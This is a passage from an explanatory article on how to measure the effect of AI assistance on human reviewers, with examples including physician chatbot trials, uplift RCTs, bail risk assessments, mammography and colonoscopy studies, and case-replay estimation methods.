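In a parallel-group trial, some reviewers work only alone and others only with AI. Both groups can judge the same cases, so neither gets harder ones. The unaided reviewers never see the AI's output, so they cannot learn from it, as someone who works in both conditions might. The aided reviewers can also spend weeks getting used to the tool without affecting the unaided baseline.

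Separate groups give a larger standard error, but testing people before assigning them reduces it. Everyone first judges some separate cases alone, and the analysis adjusts for those scores as METR adjusted for forecasts. If the correlation between the earlier and later scores is 0.7, the adjustment removes about half the variation between people, so the trial needs about half as many people.

### Physicians with a chatbot

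Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI assistance on 101 generalist physicians in the United States. The physicians wrote management plans for patients, based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician received six of the 100 cases, two in each of three conditions:

- with internet search and medical reference works, but no AI
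- with a chat window for OpenAI's GPT-5.4
- with any resource they liked, including commercial AI products for doctors.

In this split design, each physician worked in all three conditions without seeing any case twice. Each condition produced 202 plans, about two per case. Physicians might apply what they learned from the AI to later unaided cases. To limit this effect, Wu and colleagues varied the order of the conditions and adjusted for each case's position in the sequence.

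Recall and precision here refer to actions within a case, such as ordering a blood test. At least three doctors had rated each possible action on a nine-point scale from harmful to necessary. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that a plan includes, and precision is the share of its rated actions that are appropriate. Both measures give the most serious errors 24 times the weight of mild ones, and F1 is the main score.

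Physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not. The difference was larger when Wu and colleagues compared physicians who actually used AI with those who did not. They treat that comparison as exploratory because skilled physicians may use AI more often, or physicians may turn to it for harder cases.

Many physicians made little use of the help. The transcripts cover 222 cases in which a physician messaged the assistant, with an average of 1.8 messages per case. Physicians often left out appropriate actions the assistant suggested, and they still scored below leading AI models working alone. If they had added everything the assistant recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the assistant's answers.

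Part of the gain may come from more complete writing rather than better medical judgment. An AI grader compared the plans with the list of actions, and it often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. The assistant may have reminded physicians to write down steps they would have taken anyway.

Wu and colleagues had published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private, so they also checked whether publication had contaminated the test. To see what memorisation would look like, they gave one model the public answers in its instructions and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the evaluated AI systems showed this pattern.

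The check concerned the AI systems' own scores. The physicians took part before the release, so they could not have looked up the published answers. But a later study of people with AI could use the same split between public and private cases. If AI raised people's scores much more on the public cases, memorised answers would be the likely reason.

### Human uplift studies

A human uplift study tests whether access to AI improves people's performance. Some of these studies involve dangerous tasks, such as creating a biological threat with a chatbot's help, and their results can influence whether a company releases a model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials, six focused on biology and seven examined misuse by attackers.

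One common worry was that people in the control group would use AI. Patients in the control group of a drug trial usually cannot get hold of the drug, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Suppose AI adds 10 points to the score of anyone who uses it, and that 70% of the AI group and 10% of the control group do so. The groups' averages then differ by only 6 points. If the researchers know who used AI, they can estimate the effect of using it:

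effect of use = difference in average score / difference in the share using AI = 6 / (0.70 − 0.10) = 10 points.

In general, this is the effect on people who would use AI if the study gave them access, but not otherwise. The formula assumes that assignment affects scores only through AI use, which would be false if people in the control group were disappointed and stopped trying. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, recommend reporting the plain difference between the assigned groups as the main result and this estimate as a check.

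Researchers can also prevent some cheating and make the rest easier to detect. Kelly and colleagues recommend activity logs and screen recordings. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit to using AI without penalty. Paying people for good results makes their effort more realistic, but gives the control group a reason to cheat.

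Participants usually know whether they have AI, and their expectations may change how hard they work. Researchers can at least hide the assignment from graders. They can also give both groups the same software, with the AI features switched off for the control group, so that a better interface does not look like an effect of AI.

The AI may change during a study. One interviewee was designing a cybersecurity experiment when a model began refusing more requests, although its name had not changed. If an update reaches all participants in the same way, the study still measures the effect of access to AI, but the AI is a changing system rather than a fixed model. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, the two groups have effectively received different treatments. A provider can prevent this by keeping one version available until the study ends.

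The studies in the interviews had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, with 55 people in each group, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Kelly and colleagues advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and using a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims. That would take about 330 participants in total for an effect of 0.4 and 590 for an effect of 0.3. The stricter threshold protects against false claims that AI helps. But in a study of biological weapons, missing a real effect may be the more dangerous error, and a small trial that finds no significant uplift is weak evidence of safety.

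Nobody has yet shown that following Kelly and colleagues' 33 guidelines produces more reliable studies. Following them also takes resources that small teams may lack. But several of the most useful ones take little effort, such as recording the exact model version and stating what the control group could use. One of the researchers interviewed complained that companies' published summaries often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

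### A coin flip for each bail hearing

The Dane County experiment randomised whether the judge saw a risk assessment at each hearing. The assessment is a fixed formula based on age and criminal history, far simpler than a modern AI model. It scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and recommends cash bail or release on a signature.

The formula produced a recommendation for every case, even when the judge did not see it. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore count how often the judge agreed with it in both conditions:

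| | Hearings | Cash bail | Judge agreed with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment hidden | 943 | 238 (25.2%) | 659 (69.9%) |
| Assessment shown | 948 | 243 (25.6%) | 716 (75.5%) |

The judge followed the recommendation more often after seeing it, but imposed cash bail about equally often with and without it. So the assessment seems to have changed who had to pay bail rather than how many people did. Whether those changes were improvements depends on what those people would have done after release.

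### Measuring a change in errors without knowing the errors

Suppose a positive case is a person who would be arrested for a new crime if released on a signature, and imposing cash bail flags the case. A miss is then a release on a signature followed by a new arrest, and a false alarm is an unnecessary demand for cash bail. Because of the selective labels problem, court records show the outcome of a release on a signature only for people who got one, so researchers cannot tell true positives from false alarms.

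Here is an invented example with 1,000 hearings in each condition:

| | Assessment hidden | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again (misses) | 180 | 165 |
| Released, not arrested again (true negatives) | 570 | 585 |
| Cash bail (true positives and false alarms) | 250 | 250 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that the difference in errors can still be calculated. The argument runs as follows:

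1. Chance decided which hearings included the assessment. Apart from chance differences, both groups therefore contain the same number of people who would not be arrested again after release. Call this number *N*.
2. The judge either released each of these people or imposed cash bail. In both groups, *N* is therefore the number of true negatives plus the number of false alarms.
3. There are 15 more true negatives with the assessment, so there must be 15 fewer false alarms, whatever *N* is.
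4. The court records show directly that there are also 15 fewer misses.
5. The assessment therefore prevented 30 errors in 1,000 hearings, or 3 percentage points.

If a false alarm is *w* times as harmful as a miss, the general formula is

change in harm = change in misses − *w* × change in true negatives.

The error rate in either condition remains unknown because it depends on *N*. If *N* is 670, the judge makes 280 errors without the assessment and 250 with it. If *N* is 770, the judge makes 380 errors without it and 350 with it, so the difference is again 30.

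Recall is harder to compare. If *N* is 670, there are 330 positive cases, and recall rises from 45% to 50%. If *N* is 770, there are only 230, and recall rises from 22% to 28%. Researchers can tell that the judge missed 8% fewer positive cases (165 instead of 180), but not how many percentage points recall rose. Precision without the assessment also depends on *N*, and would be 60% if *N* is 670 and 20% if it is 770.

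The method requires that the arrested person not know whether the judge saw the assessment. If the judge told them that a formula had classed them as high-risk, they might behave differently afterwards, and step 1 would no longer hold.

### Little or no gain for the judge

In the real data, the assessment did not significantly change the judge's misses, false alarms or overall error rate. A rough calculation, without the statistical adjustments that Ben-Michael and colleagues used, gives a 95% interval for the change in the error rate of about 7 percentage points either side of the estimate. An improvement of 3 points, as in the example, could therefore easily have gone undetected, although they describe their estimates as relatively precise. The data also covered only about 40% of the cases in the experiment, and they present the results as an illustration of their method.

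Learning may also have hidden some of the effect. The same judge decided hearings with and without the assessment, and may have learned how the formula weighs a criminal record, which would have made unaided decisions more like aided ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to reduce the chance that one hearing influenced another, but this would not stop the judge from learning general lessons.

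Their definition of a correct decision also ignores whether cash bail would have prevented the crime. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have been arrested again after release on a signature, but some people pay the money and go home, so they could still commit the crime.

The experiment had no hearings decided by the formula alone, so researchers can only put limits on how well it would have done. When the formula recommended release but the judge imposed cash bail, no one knows what would have happened if the defendant had been released. The limits were still narrow enough to show that using the formula alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did.

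### A screening trial with more than 100,000 women

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomised the women being screened for breast cancer, not the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read mammograms scored 10, and one read the rest.

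| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The gain in recall was statistically significant (p = 0.031). According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

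These results compare two ways of organising screening, which is the right comparison for a hospital choosing between them. They do not show how much better one radiologist becomes with AI, because the AI also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. The smaller workload does not show that anyone read faster either, since much of the reduction must have come from using one reader instead of two.

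### Finding the cancers that screening missed

Precision is fairly easy to measure in screening, because women with suspicious mammograms come back for further tests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures for MASAI's first 80,033 women. Radiologists called back 2.2% of the women in the AI group and found cancer in 6.1 per 1,000 screened, a precision of about 28%. In the control group, they called back 2.0% and found cancer in 5.1 per 1,000, a precision of about 26%.

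Recall is much harder to measure because it requires the number of missed cancers, and nobody biopsies the roughly 98% of women whose mammograms looked normal. The Dane County records had the opposite gap, since researchers learned the outcomes only for people the judge had not flagged.

The usual solution is to wait. Some missed cancers grow until they cause symptoms, and doctors diagnose them before the next screening. These are called interval cancers. After two years, MASAI had recorded 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Working back from the reported recall, radiologists had found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it:

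recall with AI = 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

recall without AI = 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The AI group had about 420 known cancers and the control group about 355. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed there afterwards, which leaves a gap of 65. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, and chance would seldom produce a gap this large. The control group probably had more cancers than the AI group that were still undiagnosed after two years, which would account for much of the gap.

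If so, the control group's true recall is below 73.8%, and the follow-up understates how many more cancers radiologists found with AI. If both groups had the same number of cancers, the ratio of their recalls equals the ratio of cancers found, 338/262, or 1.29. The ratio calculated from follow-up is only 1.09.

But some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The expert panel considers this less likely because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, though their size alone is not enough to tell. The next rounds of screening would help to show whether AI mainly found cancers earlier, because the control group's total should then catch up.

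Follow-up also counts cancers that no radiologist could have seen at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in 37 and none in the other 82. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which used three-dimensional mammograms, radiologists classed eight of 46 interval cancers as clear misses, 19 as invisible at screening, and the rest as showing subtle signs. Including the invisible cancers makes it harder to detect a difference between the two groups.

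### What realism costs

Live cases have natural prevalence, and the decisions have real consequences. But with so few positive cases, even a very large trial can leave important questions unanswered. In the MASAI trial, the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

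England is starting a trial with nearly 700,000 women, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will take three years and cost £10 million. That is about £14 per woman, but the total is far beyond the budget of most laboratory studies.

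A long trial may also end with results for an old product. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The two versions did about equally well on interval cancers, so the upgrade may not have helped with the cancers that radiologists most often miss. A realistic setting also doesn't guarantee that the results apply elsewhere. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* points out that MASAI tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

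A laboratory trial with separate groups of reviewers is quicker and can measure recall with a few hundred mammograms instead of 100,000, but reviewers may behave differently in the laboratory than they do at work.

Spillover is possible in both designs. If chance assigns live cases, the same reviewers usually work in both conditions and can apply the AI's lessons to unaided cases. If chance assigns people, they can still learn from colleagues in the other group. Researchers can reduce both problems by assigning whole teams or hospitals to one condition, but people in the same team tend to perform alike, so each additional member provides less new information. The required sample grows by a factor of

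1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of people in each team and *ρ* is the correlation between members of the same team. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 200 reviewers provide about as much information as 105 assigned individually.

The loss is much greater when researchers randomise whole hospitals. If ten hospitals contribute 1,000 cases each, even a correlation of 0.02 between cases from the same hospital reduces the 10,000 cases to the equivalent of about 480 independent ones. Assigning individual cases will usually give a more accurate answer, unless reviewers learn a lot from the AI that they can apply when working without it.

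## Recovering the human-only baseline after deployment

A hospital can run a randomised trial only while some of its cases are still reviewed without AI. Once every radiologist uses the AI tool on every scan, new records contain only AI-assisted decisions. Researchers can then estimate the human-only baseline from records made before the tool arrived, or they can give a sample of finished cases to new reviewers who work without it.

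### Records from before and after

Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared Danish women who had breast screening before and after the introduction of AI. The precision figures below come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, and the cohort sizes from HealthDay's *AI cuts radiologists' workload in mammography screening*:

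| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Women called back | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| False alarms | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Precision | 22.6% | 33.6% |

This comparison took little work for its size because the records already existed and nobody had to judge a case twice. But the date of screening, rather than chance, determined which women were screened with AI, and other things may have changed between the two periods.

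A higher threshold alone cannot explain these figures, because radiologists who flag fewer women should find fewer cancers. A change in case mix could explain part of them. If cancer had been 17% more common in the later group, radiologists would have found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 instead of 7.0 without getting any better at detecting them. But that would not explain why false alarms fell by nearly a third.

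Hospitals also choose new thresholds and procedures when they introduce AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that callbacks fell by 20% in the Danish programme but rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It suggests that whether callbacks rise or fall depends on where a programme sets its threshold and how it settles disagreements, not on the algorithm. A before-and-after comparison therefore measures the tool together with the rules for using it. Software updates complicate the comparison further, so the records need to show which version each reviewer used.

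### Adding a comparison group

Researchers can remove some of these changes by tracking similar work that the AI did not touch. This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect of AI = change in the cases with AI − change in the cases without it.

*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) applied it to 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals. The AI detected lung nodules, so it could help with chest scans but not with head or abdominal scans. The same 74 radiologists drafted reports on both kinds of scan throughout, which rules out staff turnover as an explanation.

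At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, the average drafting time rose from 6.09 to 7.18 minutes for chest scans in the first year with AI, and from 7.70 to 7.90 minutes for other scans. AI therefore added an estimated time of about 0.9 minutes, though this increase could be due to chance. At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, chest reports became 0.76 minutes faster in the first year and a further 1.83 minutes faster in the second, while other reports hardly changed. The estimated saving by the second year was 2.66 minutes.

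Combining the two hospitals gave a statistically significant increase of 0.86 minutes, but this is probably misleading. Before AI, 79% of the chest reports came from Changgung, where they took about six minutes. Afterwards, 75% came from Anzhen, where they had taken about nine minutes before AI. Even if AI had made no difference at either hospital, this shift would have made chest reports look about 1.8 minutes slower relative to other reports. The analysis adjusted for hospital, but it used the same adjustment for all scans. Chest scans took longer than other scans at Anzhen and less time at Changgung, so a single adjustment could not correct for the shift.

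Difference-in-differences also assumes that both kinds of work would have followed the same trend without AI. The trends in Beijing were similar before the AI arrived, but Anzhen's second year with AI fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study left out January to August 2020, yet chest scans may have changed afterwards in ways that head scans did not.

### The reviewer changes too

Switching the AI off for a few weeks would give an unaided baseline with today's patients and procedures. However, a radiologist who has worked with AI for years may no longer read images as they did before. Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect measures this change.

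Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, looked for changes in how three senior radiologists detected nodules. The radiologists had reported 980 chest CT scans before their hospital introduced AI. After about 26 months of routine AI use, they stopped using it and each reread their own scans unaided. They read the same scans again after three months of working without AI.

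| Reading, always without AI | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 370 (37.8%) |
| After about 26 months of AI use | 260 (26.5%) |
| After three months without AI | 423 (43.2%) |

Most of the difference came from nodules of 5 mm or less. One explanation is that the radiologists had come to rely on the AI to find small nodules and, during the break, recovered the habit of looking for them themselves.

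But the study also reuses its cases. Few radiologists would remember an ordinary scan after more than two years, so memory probably had little influence on the first rereading. The final reading came only about three months later, after the radiologists had already read all 980 scans once for the study. Practice or a second look may have added to the recovery, since recovery alone does not explain why the final figure is higher than the original one.

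The original readings were also ordinary clinical reports, while the radiologists did both rereadings for a study, using only the images. This difference could explain some of the initial drop, but not the later rise. Without a reference standard, nobody knows how many of the extra nodules were real, so the radiologists may have changed their threshold for reporting a nodule rather than their ability to find one.

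Splitting the scans would have avoided the repeated rereading. Each radiologist could have reread a random half right after they stopped using the AI and the other half after the break. A difference between the halves could still come from practice, but not from having recently seen the same scans.

### Does AI weaken unaided colonoscopy?

Colonoscopy studies avoid the problem of repeated cases because every examination involves a new patient. They usually measure the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Unlike recall, this rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas.

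In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

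The patients and the workload had also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, with or without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggested that this increase, rather than the AI, might explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex but could not adjust for everything that differed between the two groups.

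Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression would help explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but not why they fell at all four, unless rates across the centres happened to be unusually high during the baseline period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the fall was mainly in the detection of less serious growths.

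The study also shows that the choice of baseline can reverse the apparent effect of AI. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, which was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unaided examinations in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before AI was introduced. Either difference could be due to chance, but if AI use had weakened unaided detection, the comparison within the same months would make the tool look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in earlier randomised trials, whose control groups included endoscopists who also worked with AI.

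In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists may simply redirect their attention when a tool reliably takes over part of the job. They recommend monitoring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work with the AI off. Those periods would also supply a current unaided baseline. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

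Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
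|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group appeared to keep over half of its gain after losing the AI, almost entirely because the mix of endoscopists doing the examinations changed. Three of the seven did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If everyone in the group had kept their original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8% because the others did more of the examinations. Adjusting for the endoscopist and the patients removed nearly all of the difference.

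The confidence intervals for both groups exclude a fall as large as the Polish estimate. The Norwegian measure does not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, though, so it could have missed a decline in detecting them.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients over three years at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half its endoscopy rooms. Unaided detection did not decline, and endoscopists who had high detection rates before AI seemed to get better even without it. Henry and East (2026) objected in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that endoscopists had found more invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI (31, versus 16 in those examined with it). In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers suggested that the two groups of patients differed in ways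 the matching had missed. They also acknowledged that endoscopists may have learned from the AI and used those skills when working without it.

Using AI may make reviewers worse at working without it, make them better, or leave them much the same. A hospital deciding whether AI was worth introducing therefore needs to compare AI-assisted review with the work of reviewers who never had AI, while a hospital planning for a system failure needs to know how well its current staff would do without it.

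### Replaying finished cases

Replay means giving a finished case to a different reviewer who works without AI. It uses current cases, so changes in case mix over the years do not matter. If current staff do the replays, the results show how well they work without the tool, which reflects any skills they have gained or lost by using it.

In the simplest version, researchers draw a random sample of cases and compare the original aided judgments with new unaided ones. Random selection is important because if a hospital replays only the cases that led to complaints, it will select cases on which the aided reviewer did badly, and AI will look harmful.

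Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans*, propose a more elaborate method called TEAM-DESIGN, which also uses the cases that nobody replays:

1. On a small pilot set of cases, researchers collect results for the person with AI, the person alone and the AI alone.
2. They use the pilot to build a model that predicts the unaided result from information recorded about each case.
3. They give every other case a replay probability, which must be above zero, and let chance decide which cases to replay.
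4. They calculate a score for each case and average the scores.

The score is

aided result − predicted unaided result − (actual unaided result − predicted unaided result) / replay probability.

The last term corrects the prediction and applies only to replayed cases. Dividing by the replay probability weights each replayed case to also represent similar cases that nobody replayed. If that probability is 0.2, for example, one case in five is replayed, so each correction counts five times.

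Here is an invented example in which 1 means a correct judgment and 0 a wrong one:

| Case | Aided result | Predicted unaided result | Replay probability | Actual unaided result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 − 0.5 + 0.5/0.5 = 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.8 − 0.2/0.4 = −0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | not replayed | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | not replayed | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

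The scores add up to 0.8, so the estimated gain from AI is 0.8/4 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how the correction works.

Case 1 can score 1.5, even though AI can have improved its result by at most 1, because the score is only correct on average. Researchers had a 50% chance of replaying the case, and without the replay it would have scored 0.5. The two scores average to 1, which is the true gain, since the reviewer was right with AI and wrong without it. The same reasoning applies to every case, so poor predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it.

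The method also works for decision time, with seconds in place of ones and zeros. For recall, researchers would use only the positive cases. Precision is a ratio, so they would estimate the numbers of unaided true positives and false alarms separately and then calculate precision from those two estimates.

### Choosing which cases to replay

Replays are most useful where the prediction is poor, because a good prediction leaves little to correct. They should also be more frequent where they are cheap. In Khosravi and Huo's rule, the replay probability for a given comparison is proportional to

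√(expected squared prediction error / cost of the replay),

within the limits set for the probabilities. If two cases are equally hard to predict but one costs four times as much to replay, researchers replay it half as often.

TEAM-DESIGN tests whether a person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Each comparison needs its own replays, and the person with AI must do better in both. The method therefore allocates more replays to whichever comparison is harder to settle, usually because its estimated gain is close to the minimum required. Halving the distance between the gain and that minimum quadruples the number of cases needed.

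Khosravi and Huo tested the method on simulated data in which they knew the true results. Each simulation had 3,000 cases and, in the main setting, enough money for about 1,200 replays. They compared TEAM-DESIGN with Neyman allocation, a standard rule that considers prediction error and cost but not how close each comparison is, and with uniform replay, which treats all cases alike. The table shows how often each method correctly concluded that the person with AI beat both alternatives:

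| | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison is harder | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Both are about equally hard | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| Human replays cost five times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

TEAM-DESIGN did worse when the comparisons were about equally hard, because there was no imbalance to exploit and errors in the pilot could misallocate replays. When the person with AI was no better than the person alone, only 3.6% of simulations wrongly showed a win over both alternatives.

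The advantage also depends on the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, TEAM-DESIGN and Neyman allocation both succeeded about 30% of the time, and with 10,000 both nearly always did.

These figures leave out the cost of the pilot. Each of its 500 cases needed one judgment by the person alone and one by the AI alone, for a total of 1,000 extra judgments, nearly as many as were budgeted for the main study. A hospital with no use for the pilot data might do better to spend the money on more replays.

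In a test based on real chest X-ray data, Khosravi and Huo shifted the average results to make one comparison very close. With a fifth of the full replay budget, TEAM-DESIGN's typical error was 0.0104, compared with 0.0157 for Neyman allocation. But the true gain was only about 0.010, so even TEAM-DESIGN could not reliably distinguish it from zero. None of these tests applied the method to a working deployment.

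When the only comparison of interest is how much AI helps human reviewers, TEAM-DESIGN gives the same replay probabilities as Neyman allocation. In the simulations, Neyman allocation did little better than uniform replay unless some replays cost more than others. A plain random sample of cases is therefore a sensible start when all replays cost about the same.

### Who can do the replays

The new reviewers must not have seen the case or learned its outcome. That rules out the original reviewer and any colleague who has heard about the case, so an exposure log is useful here too.

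The case file can also reveal the answer. Before replaying an X-ray, researchers have to remove the AI's marks, the final report and any later test results. A programmer needs the code as it was before the fix, without the project's later history. Researchers cannot replay some cases, such as a bail hearing or a live colonoscopy.

Because a different person does the replay, differences in skill can look like an effect of AI. Hospitals can reduce this problem by assigning replays at random among the same staff who do the aided work, excluding anyone who knows the case. But current staff have already used AI, so their replays cannot measure how people who never used it would perform. Recruits who have never used it may differ from current staff in training and experience, and they will become harder to find.

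Replay reviewers usually know that no patient depends on their answer. In the mammogram study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed fewer cancers in a laboratory session with many positive cases than they did in the clinic. If replays have a similar effect, unaided reviewers will look better than they would at work, and the benefit of AI will look smaller. To check, researchers could randomly give some replay reviewers the AI's output. They could then compare replays with and without AI in the same setting, as in a split design.

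Replay can also produce results that researchers cannot check against the original records. Suppose an unaided radiologist flags a mammogram that the original radiologist passed with the AI's help. Nobody did a biopsy, so the flag may be a false alarm or may mark a cancer that the original radiologist missed. Researchers need an expert panel or a long follow-up to tell which, and if they count every such flag as a false alarm, they will make unaided reviewers look worse than they are.

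## Where the designs agree and disagree

Comparing different studies cannot show how much the design affected a result, because the studies also differ in their reviewers, cases and AI tools. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to isolating the design's effect by running three designs with the same AI and the same collection of cases. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients of Stanford University's healthcare system.

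The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's output, or with both. The AI used only the X-ray, and both it and the radiologists gave a probability for each finding. The main analysis covers two broad findings, clouding of the lungs and abnormalities in the middle of the chest. For the reference standard, five experienced chest specialists read every case, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%.

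- In the split design, 159 radiologists judged 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and nobody saw a patient twice.
- In the crossed design, 33 radiologists judged the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. Every session included all four conditions, and each patient moved to a new condition in the next session.
- In the unaided-first design, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI, then read them all again with it in the same session.

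### Accuracy and agreement with the AI

Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the gap between a radiologist's probability and the reference standard, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. A radiologist who gives a probability of 30% to a finding that is present has an error of 0.7. The researchers also measured the gap between the radiologist's probability and the AI's.

When radiologists had only the X-ray, their average error across the three designs was 0.226. The AI raised it by 0.003 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.011), so on average it made little or no difference. Clinical history lowered the error by 0.009, or 4%. The radiologists' average distance from the AI's answers fell from 0.212 to 0.172 when they had its help, so they did not ignore it.

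Adding up the estimates for each design and session, which combine readings with and without clinical history, gives the following:

| | Error alone | Change with AI | Distance from AI, alone | Change with AI | Seconds alone | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.218 | +0.002 | 0.220 | −0.040 | 159 | +4 |
| Crossed, session 1 | 0.245 | +0.009 | 0.202 | −0.039 | 206 | +11 |
| Crossed, session 2 | 0.230 | −0.002 | 0.185 | −0.033 | 161 | +5 |
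| Crossed, session 3 | 0.220 | +0.005 | 0.187 | −0.038 | 140 | +5 |
| Crossed, session 4 | 0.222 | +0.007 | 0.183 | −0.030 | 126 | +4 |
| Unaided-first | 0.210 | +0.002 | 0.239 | −0.046 | not estimated | not estimated |

The AI's effects are similar in every row. A joint test found no significant differences between designs and sessions in the AI's effect on error (p = 0.92) or on distance from the AI (p = 0.61).

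However, the comparison is fairly imprecise. The split and unaided-first designs give estimates of the AI's effect on error, and the 95% interval for the difference between them extends about 0.016 either side of zero. The comparison could therefore have missed a bias nearly twice as large as the benefit of clinical history.

The designs' agreement on accuracy is also limited evidence against carryover, because the AI had almost no average effect on accuracy. If seeing the AI's advice does not make radiologists more accurate, remembering it later should not either. The distance between radiologists' assessments and the AI's is a better test of carryover, because the AI clearly changed that distance.

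### Did the radiologists remember the AI's advice?

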